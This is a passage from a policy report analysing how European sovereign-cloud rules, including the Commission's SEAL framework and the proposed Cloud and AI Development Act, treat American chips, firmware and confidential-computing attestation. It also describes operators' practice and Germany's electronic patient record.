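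According to the DSK, the protection loses its promised effect if the operator has to give a third party physical access to the hardware, or has to hand over or exchange keys or certificates on it. The same applies if the user does not trust the assurances of the manufacturer or the operator. The DSK doesn't mention American law, but its wording covers an operator acting under legal compulsion, a case the Swiss brief leaves out.

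The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's counterpart to ANSSI, began to include confidential computing in C5, its catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, when it adopted a new version in April 2026. The new criteria apply to C5 audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5:2026)*.

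The BSI's leaders have spoken more about technological dependence in general. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said in 2025 that it was "unrealistic" for Germany to do everything itself in the short term. The news agency dpa reported this under the headline that digital sovereignty was unattainable for the time being, which Plattner firmly denied having said. She thinks the state has to make it possible to use foreign products safely (heise online's *Digital dependency*).

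The BSI therefore works with German cloud companies such as Ionos and StackIT, and also with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on ways to use American services under technical controls. With Google, it is studying whether encryption could make the company's cloud usable for government agencies. heise online points out that such controls would help against spying, but encryption would not stop an American president from forbidding companies to serve a country, which European customers also fear. Plattner rejects the criticism that these partnerships deepen the dependence. She argues that they teach the BSI how the American services work, so that it can prepare a realistic move away from them.

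Thomas Caspers, vice president of Germany's BSI, studied Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud and other services. He said that nobody would be able to run such offerings completely decoupled "for years to come". His remark appears in heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, an article about the BSI's C3A criteria for cloud autonomy, which are not binding in themselves.

Plattner went further on chips in July 2026. *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026) says that no government is likely to be able to build a fully independent chip supply chain in the medium or long term. It proposes mapping who depends on whom, finding where other countries need Europe, and using these points to negotiate supply guarantees with the United States, China and Taiwan. It rates each proposal from 1 to 5 for feasibility, where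 5 is easy, and for effect on sovereignty. The guarantees score 2 for feasibility and 3 for effect. A European chip production programme also scores 2 for feasibility, but 5 for effect.

A supply guarantee addresses the risk of being cut off, which the French and Swiss agencies largely leave aside because they concentrate on whether anyone can read or alter the data. But a promise to deliver chips would not necessarily cover collateral and firmware updates, so a government that wanted to keep attestation working would have to negotiate those too.

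In November 2025 the BSI and ANSSI published a joint statement on cloud sovereignty. ANSSI (2025) introduced it by writing that growing reliance on non-European technology "entails significant liabilities" for security, resilience and sovereignty. The two agencies therefore agree on the risks, although the BSI's leaders have publicly put more emphasis on managing the dependence.

### Britain, the Netherlands, the Nordic countries and the EU

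Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not appear to have published guidance on confidential computing. It does take part in a research programme with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute that aims chiefly to stop attackers from stealing AI models and other sensitive data. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) introduced the programme in January with a call for information. The government lists confidential computing among the areas that need further advances, including better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance, before they suit AI. It also asks where Britain has strong capabilities of its own and where it may need foreign partners.

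Neither the Dutch national cyber security centre nor the intelligence service AIVD seems to have a public position on confidential computing. An older government letter on cloud policy, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen (the state's official publications), requires advice from the intelligence services where state actors may pose a threat, and excludes suppliers from countries whose cyber programmes actively target Dutch interests. Its examples of interested states are Russia and China, so it offers little guidance on an American chipmaker.

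It is unclear whether any Nordic security agency has taken a position, but Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, has given attestation some legal weight. Its *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026) examines a planned service in which Volvo would process video from its trucks in a TEE run by a mobile network operator. Under EU law, companies that process personal data for someone else normally count as "processors" and have duties of their own. IMY found that the operator might not count as one, largely because Volvo would control the attestation and the keys. Volvo would still have to show that the protection works in practice.

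IMY cites ANSSI's paper but is more confident, writing that the operator would be technically incapable of reaching the content. This looks too strong, because IMY accepts later in its report that advanced attacks on the hardware can sometimes get around the protection. IMY also identifies the hardware manufacturer as the root of trust, and says this raises questions about certification, auditing and transparency.

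ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does not appear to have published a paper devoted to confidential computing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses it in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). The report suggests that confidential computing can make it easier to comply with the rules on sending data abroad when the cloud is in a country whose privacy protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. This is hard to reconcile with ANSSI's advice if the concern is that the foreign state will compel the cloud operator.

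The EDPS agrees with ANSSI about the chipmaker, however. It calls the hardware manufacturer the originating source of trust and warns that the technology generally gives no effective protection against supply-chain attacks. It therefore considers supply-chain certification essential, though ANSSI had reported only weeks earlier that no Common Criteria profile yet existed for this use of the chips.

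## What do European sovereign-cloud rules require of the chip?

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit foreign legal access and foreign power to interrupt the service. European rules for such services mostly cover who owns the company that runs the cloud, where its data centres and staff are, and which governments can give it orders. They deal much less with the processor. The European Commission's purchasing framework deducts points for foreign chips, but a cloud that runs on them can still win a contract. The EU's proposed law on sovereign clouds leaves hardware out of its criteria. Neither text mentions attestation, so a government could follow both without deciding whether it accepts an American root of trust.

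For the health ministry in the earlier example, the rules could affect where the processor comes from, who controls its firmware, who holds the keys, and whether anyone has to check an attestation report.

### The Commission's grades for the clouds it buys

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) began as part of a tender for cloud services for EU institutions. It has eight objectives: strategic, legal, data and AI, operational, supply-chain, technology and security sovereignty, plus environmental sustainability. The buyer grades a service on each objective with a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* (June 2026) adds requirements for the top three grades.

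| Grade | Who controls the service | What the guidance expects of the supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU parties, under non-EU law | No requirements |
| SEAL-1 | Non-EU parties, though EU law formally applies | No requirements |
| SEAL-2 | Non-EU parties have indirect control, and material dependencies remain | Documentation for most of the chain, and a right to audit critical suppliers |
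| SEAL-3 | Non-EU parties have only marginal control | Most services designed in the EU and deployed locally, with no subcontractors in critical services |
| SEAL-4 | The EU has complete control | Components of certified EU origin, designed and built in the EU, with no dependence on non-EU suppliers |

A service's overall grade is the lowest it gets on any objective. The buyer sets a minimum, rejects bids that fall below it, and compares the rest using a separate Sovereignty Score:

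score = sum, over the eight objectives, of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%. The strategic, operational and technology objectives count for 15% each, the legal, data and security objectives for 10% each, and the environment for 5%. Because the score is a weighted average, a bidder can make up for foreign technology with, for example, low energy use. A bid that misses the minimum grade on any objective fails regardless of its score, but bids that meet every minimum can still benefit from this trade-off.

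Chips come up under several objectives. Under the supply-chain objective, the buyer considers where key parts are made and the "jurisdiction and provenance of embedded code controlling hardware", meaning firmware. heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* lists CPUs and GPUs among the parts under scrutiny. The technology objective includes Europe's independence in processors and accelerators. The security objective includes the ability to develop and apply patches without non-EU vendors, which no operator can do for security firmware that AMD or NVIDIA has to sign. Under the strategic objective, the buyer asks whether the service could keep running securely if a vendor withdrew its support.

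Under the framework, only the customer, not the provider, should have effective control over cryptographic access to the data, a stricter rule than many commercial offerings follow. The framework doesn't specify whether the rule covers data in memory during processing. If the rule does cover such data, an operator would need something like confidential computing to comply. But the framework never mentions confidential computing, and a bidder could plausibly satisfy an evaluator with customer-held keys for stored data alone.

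### The €180 million award

On 17 April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts worth €180 million over six years to four groups of European providers. IAPP's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools* names Post Telecom, STACKIT, Scaleway and Proximus. According to webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026), the minimum was SEAL-2 and most winners reached SEAL-3. According to the site's headline, one of the four winners is a Google joint venture.

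The award prompted questions about how the Commission had applied its framework. The Commission responded with the June guidance and a short explainer, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (European Commission, 2026). The guidance describes an assessment of 43 questions. Nine concern only the contractors and subcontractors, while 19 apply to every technical layer of the service, so that evaluators can find dependencies further down. Under the guidance, a chipmaker is a supplier, meaning a company that delivers hardware or software but helps run the service only through technical support. Evaluators are supposed to examine suppliers too, including hardware suppliers controlled by parties that could undermine the buyer's sovereignty.

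At SEAL-2, the Commission accepts a service that would continue without further updates or security patches if the provider lost access to the underlying technology. A ministry whose chipmaker had stopped supplying it would be in a similar situation. The guidance does not mention attestation collateral, which would also expire.

SEAL-3 is harder to reconcile with American chips. It requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue, and "no exposure of Member States to export control measures". Taken literally, this requirement excludes any cloud that depends on new processors from AMD or NVIDIA, because the US government can restrict their export. Yet most of the winners got SEAL-3, and the European Commission describes a dependence on foreign chips. Evaluators most likely applied the requirement to orders against the cloud company and not to orders against its suppliers. This reading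 is workable, but it makes SEAL-3 a weaker promise than its wording suggests.

The guidance also lets buyers deduct points based on where the processors come from without affecting the SEAL grade. Each possible answer to a question carries a number of points and a SEAL. If every answer carries SEAL-4, the question affects only the score.

SEAL-4, the top grade in the Commission's first attempt to grade sovereignty down to the hardware, does depend on the chips. Nobody can currently reach it, and the Commission concludes that the level is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on particular supply chains, including those for chips and hardware. It suggests relaxing the level, at least temporarily, so that buyers can better distinguish between providers, especially on their exposure to hostile takeovers.

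### Scoring a European cloud on American chips

Suppose an operator is owned and run in the EU, uses European software and support staff, and fills its data centres with NVIDIA GPUs and AMD processors. It earns full marks on factors that don't involve the chips. Where the chips affect only part of a factor, it loses half the marks for that factor. The Commission's calculator assigns points to each answer, but buyers may change them, so this example weights all factors under an objective equally.

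| Objective | Weight | What the chips cost | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20 | 4 for parts made outside the EU, 4 for foreign firmware, 2 for reliance on non-EU vendors, 2 for a limited view of the makers' own suppliers | 8 |
| Technology | 15 | 3.75 for the lack of European processors and accelerators | 11.25 |
| Strategic | 15 | 1.25 for weaker security if a chipmaker withdraws support | 13.75 |
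| Security | 10 | 1 for firmware that only the chipmaker can patch | 9 |
| The other four | 40 | Nothing | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** | **18** | **82** |

A stricter evaluator might deduct two more points under the legal objective, which covers technical channels that a foreign authority could use to compel access, because signed firmware could be such a channel. A more generous one might deduct fewer than 18 points in total. The operator Safespring scored its own service in the same range, at 86.25% according to European Cloud (2026), and mentioned the prevalence of non-EU hardware as a constraint. *The EU just defined Sovereign Cloud, here is our score* (Melin, 2025), by Safespring's business development manager, describes the exercise.

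Even if the operator reached SEAL-4 on the other seven objectives, its chips would break the supply-chain objective's rule against non-EU suppliers and limit the overall grade to SEAL-3. SEAL-3 would have been enough for the April tender.

The 18 lost points also don't change the ranking if every bidder uses American processors, because each loses about the same number. Chips would affect the result only if a bidder offered European ones or depended on foreign hardware much less than the others. The supply-chain factors don't distinguish friendly countries from hostile ones, so a Chinese accelerator would count as non-EU just as an American one would.

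Switching on confidential computing would not clearly raise or lower the operator's score. It could help to show that only the customer controls access to the data, but evaluators have no instruction to give credit for it, and it adds a dependence on the American makers' collateral. Under security, the guidance calls for Common Criteria evaluation at EAL2 for SEAL-2, EAL3 for SEAL-3 and EAL4 to 5 for SEAL-4. It doesn't specify which components need the evaluation, and none of the chip platforms had been through one when ANSSI wrote its paper. If a buyer decided that the chip's TEE needed one, the operator could have trouble meeting even SEAL-2.

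### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework governs the European Commission's own purchases and is optional for other buyers. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules for the whole public sector in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would create four Union assurance levels for cloud services. Every public body would need at least level 1. Member states would use risk assessments to identify activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence, and those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. A public body could depart from these requirements in exceptional cases, for instance if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate.

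The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Union assurance level | Foreign control of the provider | Foreign software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, if the provider is established in the EU | No restriction on origin | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed, if the provider can prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | Allowed, with source-code audits of security-relevant parts, controls against remote tampering and a migration plan | An independent auditor |
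| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the country | As at level 2 | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Not allowed | No foreign entity may have effective control over its design, development or maintenance | An independent auditor |

Annex II places hardware "outside of the scope" of all four levels. The servers must be in the EU, but the rules do not restrict where their processors were designed or made. The European operator in the example could not get past SEAL-3 under the purchasing framework, but it could apparently reach the highest level under the Act.

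Firmware makes this less certain. The annex takes its definitions of hardware and software from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. Firmware consists of computer code, and if the software rules apply to it, an operator at level 2 or 3 would need source-code audits of AMD's and NVIDIA's security firmware, which would require the makers' cooperation. At level 4, the firmware would be disqualifying because an American company controls its development and maintenance. The exclusion of hardware would then make little difference, because a modern processor does not work without its firmware.

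The annexes name firmware only twice, in similar passages that have auditors check whether the operator's change-management procedures cover updates to firmware and BIOS, the code that starts a computer. The check is meant to keep out remote features that could disrupt or tamper with a system. This suggests that the drafters saw firmware as something the operator should install carefully, without thinking much about who writes it. That narrower reading is probably the intended one, because practically no cloud would qualify for level 4 under the broad reading. But an auditor could defend the broad reading from the text, so it would be better for Parliament and the Council to settle the point before the law takes effect.

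The Act is stricter than the framework about where keys are kept, but looser about who holds them. From level 2 upward, the provider's assets must be in the EU, and the annexes count any cryptographic materials that enable the service as assets. Encrypted data count as customer data, so a provider could not justify sending them abroad by saying that nobody there can read them. But the criteria do not require the customer to hold the keys, so a European operator could keep them in its own data centre and still qualify, even though it could then read the customer's data.

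### Foreign orders that miss the provider

The Act's safeguards against foreign interference apply to the cloud provider and to subcontractors that contract directly with it and help deliver the service. At level 2, an American-owned provider in Europe would have to show that the US government could not access customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider apply American sanctions. These safeguards would usually not cover a US order telling AMD or NVIDIA to stop supplying firmware and attestation collateral, because the chipmaker is usually neither the provider nor such a subcontractor.

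For software, Levels 2 and 3 require a documented plan for moving away from a foreign vendor's security-relevant components if the vendor fails or a third country imposes restrictions. The operator has to identify an alternative, or at least a solution with minimal functions, and test the switch. The Act contains no matching duty for processors, so an operator could have a tested plan for replacing its American database but no plan for losing access to attestation collateral.

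The criteria on customer data and subcontractors could have unintended effects on attestation. Customer data, including metadata and telemetry, must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. NVIDIA's online verifier collects IP addresses and GPU identities, which might count as customer data if they result from the customer's use of the service. The annexes leave open whether they do. An auditor might also treat NVIDIA as a subcontractor if the operator has a contract with it for verification, and at level 3 a subcontractor under American control would normally disqualify the service. Running the verifier in Europe would avoid most of these problems.

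The Commission could exempt countries from the ban on foreign control at level 3, but not at level 4. To qualify, a country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It could not have measures that compel a cloud provider to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that European law doesn't recognise, or that impede the provider's supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would probably fail these tests. The June order against Anthropic relied on export-control powers that the US government could try to use against a cloud provider, although Anthropic is not one under the Act.

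### European chips as a bonus

The Act promotes European chips through incentives. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would have to consider "Union added value". This includes whether the bidder uses computing, storage and networking hardware designed or made in the EU, as far as the market and the technical requirements allow. Where they do not allow this, a bidder could still earn credit for non-EU hardware that strengthens Europe's security of supply, which could include American processors.

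The European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120 points for added value, and the criterion may not decide the award. European hardware accounts for only part of those 15 points. The bonus could help a nearly competitive European chip, but it would rarely make up for a large difference in performance or price.

Most of the other references to chips concern industrial policy. The Commission could give data centres special status for using processors designed or made in the EU, and one of the Act's research "grand challenges" is to build AI servers around European semiconductors. Another challenge, on sharing industrial data without exposing it, lists "secure execution environments" among the technologies to develop. This research aim is the closest the annexes come to confidential computing, and no cloud provider has to meet it.

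Side by side, the framework and the proposed Act answer the ministry's questions quite differently:

| Question | Cloud Sovereignty Framework | Cloud and AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict where processors come from? | Only at SEAL-4; otherwise origin affects the score | No; European hardware can earn bonus points |
| Does it ask for control of firmware? | Its origin and the ability to patch it affect the assessment | It requires change procedures; whether the stricter software rules apply is unclear |
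| Who must hold the keys? | The customer should control access | No rule on who; from level 2 they must be in the EU |
| Does it require attestation or confidential computing? | No | No; secure execution appears only as a research aim |

### National schemes and the missing EU certificate

France's SecNumCloud 3.2 is older than both EU texts and takes a similar approach to foreign law. Its section 19.6 requires the provider to be headquartered in the EU and caps non-European shareholders at 24% each and 39% together. These conditions restrict who can control the provider, but they do not stop it from buying American processors. A French ministry can therefore buy a qualified service that runs on chips with an American root of trust. However, given ANSSI's position on confidential computing, an American cloud company cannot use that root of trust to qualify.

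Germany's BSI published its C3A criteria for cloud autonomy in April 2026. The criteria spell out parts of the Commission's objectives in more detail, according to arc42's *EU CSF*. The BSI expects dependence on American services to last for years, so it treats autonomy as something a buyer can measure and increase in the meantime.

A common EU certificate was supposed to replace part of this patchwork. ENISA has worked for years on a certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS, but governments disagreed about whether it should exclude providers subject to foreign law, and it is still not in force. In its June proposal, the European Commission says work on the EUCS will resume. The scheme would certify technical security, while the Cloud and AI Development Act would deal with sovereignty. Levels 2 and 3 would require a certificate of at least "substantial" assurance, and level 4 would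 require a "high" one. Until the EUCS exists, providers could use national schemes.

The separation could make the EUCS easier to adopt, but attestation involves both technical and sovereignty matters. The certificate could cover the technical matter of whether a TEE withstands attack. Control of the TEE's root key is a matter of sovereignty that the Act would have to cover, and it does not do so while hardware is out of scope. The Commission expects a separate revision of the Cybersecurity Act to make the hardware and software supply chain more trustworthy. Of the EU measures now under discussion, that revision seems the most natural place for rules about chipmakers.

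### Too weak, too strict or too vague

As of 18 November 2026, the Act was still going through the EU's legislative process. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about market access. Members of the European Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). On its blog, the law firm Covington says it expects the sovereignty levels to be one of the main political disputes when Parliament and the Council negotiate the final text (Inside Global Tech).

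Critics who want more independence from American companies think the Act does too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign" services that involve the big American cloud companies. They also object to the exclusion of hardware, because software and hardware dependence are closely connected, and want the assessment to include critical components and their supply chains.

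The Commission defends its rules against the general charge on grounds of proportionality. It argues that most public services do not need the highest levels, and that the strictest rules should apply only where public order is at stake. This is a reasonable defence of level 1 for a municipal library, but it does not explain why a defence ministry at level 4 should have to examine who maintains its software and not who makes its processors. The Commission's experience with SEAL-4 is a better explanation, since a strict hardware rule there left buyers with no options.

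The technology industry makes the opposite complaint. Kasper Peters of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, made it on the day of the proposal in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters (2026)). The Commission argues that the Act would reduce fragmentation, because member states are already developing their own definitions of a sovereign cloud, and under the Act a service recognised in one country would count as recognised in all of them. It defends the restrictions on foreign providers under an exception for public order in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement.

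Common recognition would spare providers a separate approval in each country, but Inside Global Tech points out that member states could still assign different levels to the same activity. If one country's hospitals needed level 2 and another's needed level 3, an American-owned cloud could serve only the first. The Commission could overrule a level it considered inappropriate, but probably only case by case.

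Vague criteria could also divide the market. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, warned in May 2026 that loosely defined factors lead to inconsistent or subjective assessments (*Cloud Sovereignty Criteria in Europe*, 2026). For example, because the status of firmware is uncertain, two auditors could examine the same AMD server and disagree about whether it belongs at level 4. The Commission also found that checking bidders' descriptions of their own services took considerable effort, and it wants more standard questions and evidence.

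Legislators could bring hardware into the Act without banning American chips. They could extend the duty that already applies to foreign software, requiring operators to plan for a chipmaker's withdrawal. Operators would have to work out how long their stored collateral would last, which checks would fail first, and what they would run instead. The Commission could also propose this after the law is in force, because the exclusion of hardware is in an annex that it must review at least every 18 months and may amend unless Parliament or the Council objects.

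## What do European cloud operators and regulated firms use?

The EU's rules for sovereign clouds don't specify whether buyers should trust an American signature, so operators and regulated firms have decided for themselves when choosing hardware, and most use American processors. A customer who checks an attestation report usually relies on the chipmaker's signature, but on Amazon's European cloud the signature can be Amazon's own. Germany's health system has accepted the technology most fully. It requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) for patient records and uses Intel chips to provide it.

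| Service | Who runs it | Main processors | Signature on the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | German companies owned by Amazon | Server chips managed by Amazon's Nitro system | Amazon's, for Nitro attestation |
| Microsoft Azure in Europe | Microsoft | AMD and Intel, with NVIDIA GPUs | The chipmaker's, with Microsoft software in between |
| S3NS, Bleu, Delos | European companies using Google or Microsoft software | Depends on the service | The chipmaker's, if they offer the same confidential VMs as Google and Microsoft |
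| STACKIT, OVHcloud, Scaleway | European companies | AMD and Intel, with NVIDIA GPUs | The chipmaker's, on products that support attestation |
| HammerHAI, Mistral's computing service | A German public computing centre; a French AI company | NVIDIA Grace Blackwell | NVIDIA's, if they offer GPU attestation |

### Amazon vouches for its own machines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its European Sovereign Cloud on 14 January 2026, according to the blog Towards the Cloud. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* describes it as separate from Amazon's other clouds, with its first data centres in Brandenburg. Amazon announced that a German parent company and three subsidiaries would own the infrastructure and employ EU residents to run it.

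An AWS customer can put sensitive work in a Nitro Enclave, a sealed compartment split off from the customer's virtual machine. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes how the enclave is verified. When the customer builds the enclave's software, the build tool calculates hashes of the whole image, the kernel and the application. At the running enclave's request, the Nitro hypervisor supplies a signed document containing the enclave's measurements. A key service, which the customer can run, compares these measurements with the build hashes and releases the key if they match. The measurements cover the application, which many confidential VMs leave out of theirs.

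AWS also offers attestation for a whole virtual machine. Two values in the attestation report relate to the early startup code, which AWS controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that both values stay constant so that AWS can update the code safely. Customers therefore cannot tell from these values whether AWS has changed the code.

AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places the root of trust in the Nitro system, not in an Intel or AMD processor. The root certificate for Amazon's commercial clouds lists Amazon as the organisation and the United States as the country. The certificate lasts 30 years, and each report includes the intermediate certificates that link to it, so a verifier needs little collateral. AWS tells customers to switch off revocation checking and rely on expiry dates. Verification is less likely to fail than with Intel's collateral,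 which expires within a month, but customers have no revocation list to check for leaked keys.

The European cloud may use a different root. In a security blog post, AWS promised that a European trust service provider would operate its own certificate keys, and Amazon plans for its German companies to hold the root certificates that authenticate the cloud's services. If those certificates also cover attestation, a company under German law will hold the signing key in the EU. But Amazon will still own that company, and the ministry in the earlier example would still be asking its operator to vouch for the operator's own machines.

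### American software under European management

Microsoft's and Google's clouds rely on the chipmakers for the hardware signature. In *Sovereign clouds*, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, describes its support for confidential VMs with AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX on both clouds.

Customers must still trust the cloud provider, however. *SoK*, co-written by staff of a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, examined the leading providers' offerings and found that all of the providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software. Some also intervene in the standard attestation process. A customer can therefore have to trust both AMD and Microsoft.

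Cloud providers that enrol with AMD can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of the VCEK, the signing key tied to one chip. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed it maintains for that provider, and the provider can then move workloads between its machines more easily. But a report signed with a VLEK identifies the provider instead of the individual chip, so a ministry could not use it to accept only the chips on its own list. AMD also holds the secret behind the VLEK by design, whereas it is only an inference from how AMD issues certificates that it holds the secret behind the VCEK.

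Microsoft's promises to Europe, described in the commentary *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin and Margot Edelman, 2026), are mostly about continuity of service. Microsoft has committed, in contracts with European governments and the Commission, to challenge any government order to suspend its European cloud. If it loses in court, European partners are supposed to continue the service using backup copies of Microsoft's code in Switzerland. Those copies could keep the cloud software running, but they would not contain AMD's or Intel's signing keys, so the partners would still need collateral and firmware from the chipmakers.

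European companies have controlled S3NS, Bleu and Delos from the start. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google Cloud technology. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, and the German software company SAP owns Delos. Bleu and Delos use Microsoft's cloud. These arrangements change who employs the administrators and who receives a court order about customer data, but not who can sign firmware for an AMD processor.

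### European owners, American chips

European-owned operators such as STACKIT, OVHcloud and Scaleway also remove the American software company, but they buy the same processors. An operator that uses standard AMD or Intel servers has no root of trust of its own, so any hardware attestation relies on the chipmaker's. Buyers have to check which products give them the attestation report. A customer who rents a whole physical server has the best chance of controlling the process. T Cloud Public's *Confidentiality guaranteed* advertises confidential computing on Deutsche Telekom's cloud and mentions health insurers among the technology's users.

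Two of Europe's best-known AI projects depend on NVIDIA even more. *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* (Faye, 2026) reports that HammerHAI, a publicly funded AI centre in Stuttgart, is building its service around a Hewlett Packard Enterprise system with Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral also chose Grace Blackwell for the computing service it announced in 2025. These systems pair NVIDIA's GPUs with its own Arm-based main processor, Grace, which has neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential computing normally needs a protected VM on the main processor, so customers may not get the full protection. They would then have to trust the operator, which is perhaps easier when it is a German public institution.

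### Germany's patient records

Operators of Germany's electronic patient record, the ePA, must use confidential computing. Gematik, the national agency for digital medicine, writes the specifications and approves the systems. Its draft design, *Grobkonzept ePA für alle* (2023), requires the servers to process medical data inside a TEE. Technical measures, not just contracts and background checks, must keep out the operator and its staff, including an administrator with every access right. *SoK* notes that Gematik also requires TEEs for the services that confirm patients' identities.

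A doctor's software first makes an ordinary encrypted connection to the record system. It then sets up a second encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, as Kurtze (2025) explains on gematik's technical blog. The operator can pass the messages along but cannot read them.

A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device, stores the keys and controls their use. Gematik and the operator jointly register the approved hardware and software in the HSM. Each time the TEE starts, the HSM checks its attestation and allows access to the keys only if it recognises both the hardware and the software. Before the HSM releases the key to a patient's medical data, it also checks the user's login and a signed authorisation for that patient. The HSM derives this key from a master key and the patient's insurance number, and the TEE deletes its copy when it closes.

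Intel processors have met the requirement from the beginning. Intel's *Maximum Security at the Processor Level* describes how the insurer AOK chose Intel's older SGX technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole VM, for a record system that started in January 2021. IBM later built another system on Intel chips, using software from the German company Edgeless Systems. Edgeless Systems' *Case study* puts its capacity at up to 50 million insured people, including members of AOK, Barmer and Techniker Krankenkasse, and reports that gematik certified the whole system. Both accounts come from suppliers, but they leave little doubt that a very large public service relies on an American root of trust.

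Gematik's draft treats the chip as one approved component of the system and sets no condition on who holds the root key. On an Intel machine, the attestation evidence relies on Intel's root key, so gematik's approval assumes that Intel certifies only genuine processors. The joint registration could limit the damage from a false certificate, but only if it covers individual machines and not just processor models. An imitation would then also have to copy a registered identity.

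The security review did not test the assumption about Intel. Fraunhofer SIT's *Sicherheitsanalyse der ePA für alle*, which gematik commissioned, lists 18 attacker types, including employees of the companies that develop the record system and gematik's own staff, but no chipmaker. Fraunhofer rated governments highly for technical skill, money and relevance, then recorded that it had agreed with gematik to treat their attacks as not relevant. One of gematik's security goals for the review was to keep out individual insiders at the operator, a narrower goal than keeping out a company acting under a government order.

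The Bundestag's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei der elektronischen Patientenakte „ePA für alle“* (2025) records an exchange in which members of parliament from Die Linke asked the government why the review had left out states as attackers. Heise online's *Electronic patient file* reports the government's reply that the analyses do consider foreign states, but that the formal assessment excluded the resources such attackers have. It calls the answer evasive. Leaving states out may be reasonable in a study of fraud and data theft, but it removes the attacker most likely to be able to coerce Intel. Germany has therefore accepted Intel's attestation without publicly assessing the risk that worries critics of American technology.

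Gematik also requires protection against someone with physical access to the machines, which is more than AMD, for example, promises for its technology. Part of that protection has to come from locked rooms. In the talk *Platform-level Formal Verification for Public Sector Trustworthy Computing*, gematik architect Berg (2024) described cages and locked racks as part of the existing infrastructure.

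Berg also presented a plan for a shared healthcare cloud in which gematik would become the attestation authority, deciding which workloads belong to a trusted group and certifying their membership. His diagram still includes attestation by the maker of the server or processor, because gematik cannot tell by itself whether a remote chip is genuine. Gematik would control what German health services accept, but not the hardware signature.

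Asked about geopolitical tension and interrupted trade, the German government told the Bundestag that the next generation of the health network would reduce or end its dependence on specific hardware. The answer concerned the connectors and gateways that link doctors' practices to the network, not the processors that handle the records.

### What customers ask for

Evidence on what companies want is thin, and much of it comes from sellers. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a presentation sponsored by AWS, the company's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, Mustafa Isik, draws on conversations with "thousands of customers, partners and regulators" and groups their concerns into four: where data are, who can access them, whether the service survives disruption, and how independent and transparent it is. He does not list chip origin as a separate concern, though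 it could come under independence. AWS has an interest in a definition of sovereignty that an American company can meet.

In the 2026 Trust Barometer, a public survey by the public-relations company Edelman, 63% of respondents in Germany trusted companies headquartered there and 34% trusted companies headquartered abroad, according to Edelman's Lascano Tribin. This helps explain why American cloud companies set up German subsidiaries. It is weak evidence about chips, because people who distrust a foreign company may not know or care which processor a German company uses.

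Purchases are better evidence than opinions of what European buyers accept. In the Commission's April tender, the bid that used S3NS won a contract but got a lower sovereignty rating than the three built on European technology. The Commission favored European software but did not require it. AOK's project had to buy its servers through a public tender, and the operator chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with Intel processors. AOK was legally required to protect the records, and it accepted an American chip as a way to do so.

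### Why operators do not wait for a European chip

An operator that wants to run large AI models has few alternatives to American chips. European start-ups such as Axelera and VSORA design AI chips, mainly for running trained models, but no European company appears to supply accelerators on a scale close to NVIDIA's.

SiPearl, a French company, is the best-known European designer of server processors. Its Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers, so it could replace an AMD or Intel chip in some machines but not an NVIDIA GPU. The designers of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, planned a section for Rhea1, but NVIDIA chips do most of its computing. SiPearl uses core designs from Arm, in Britain, and TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Those cores predate Arm's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, so a ministry that bought Rhea1 servers would depend less on American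 processors but would lose the kind of confidential VM that it can rent today.

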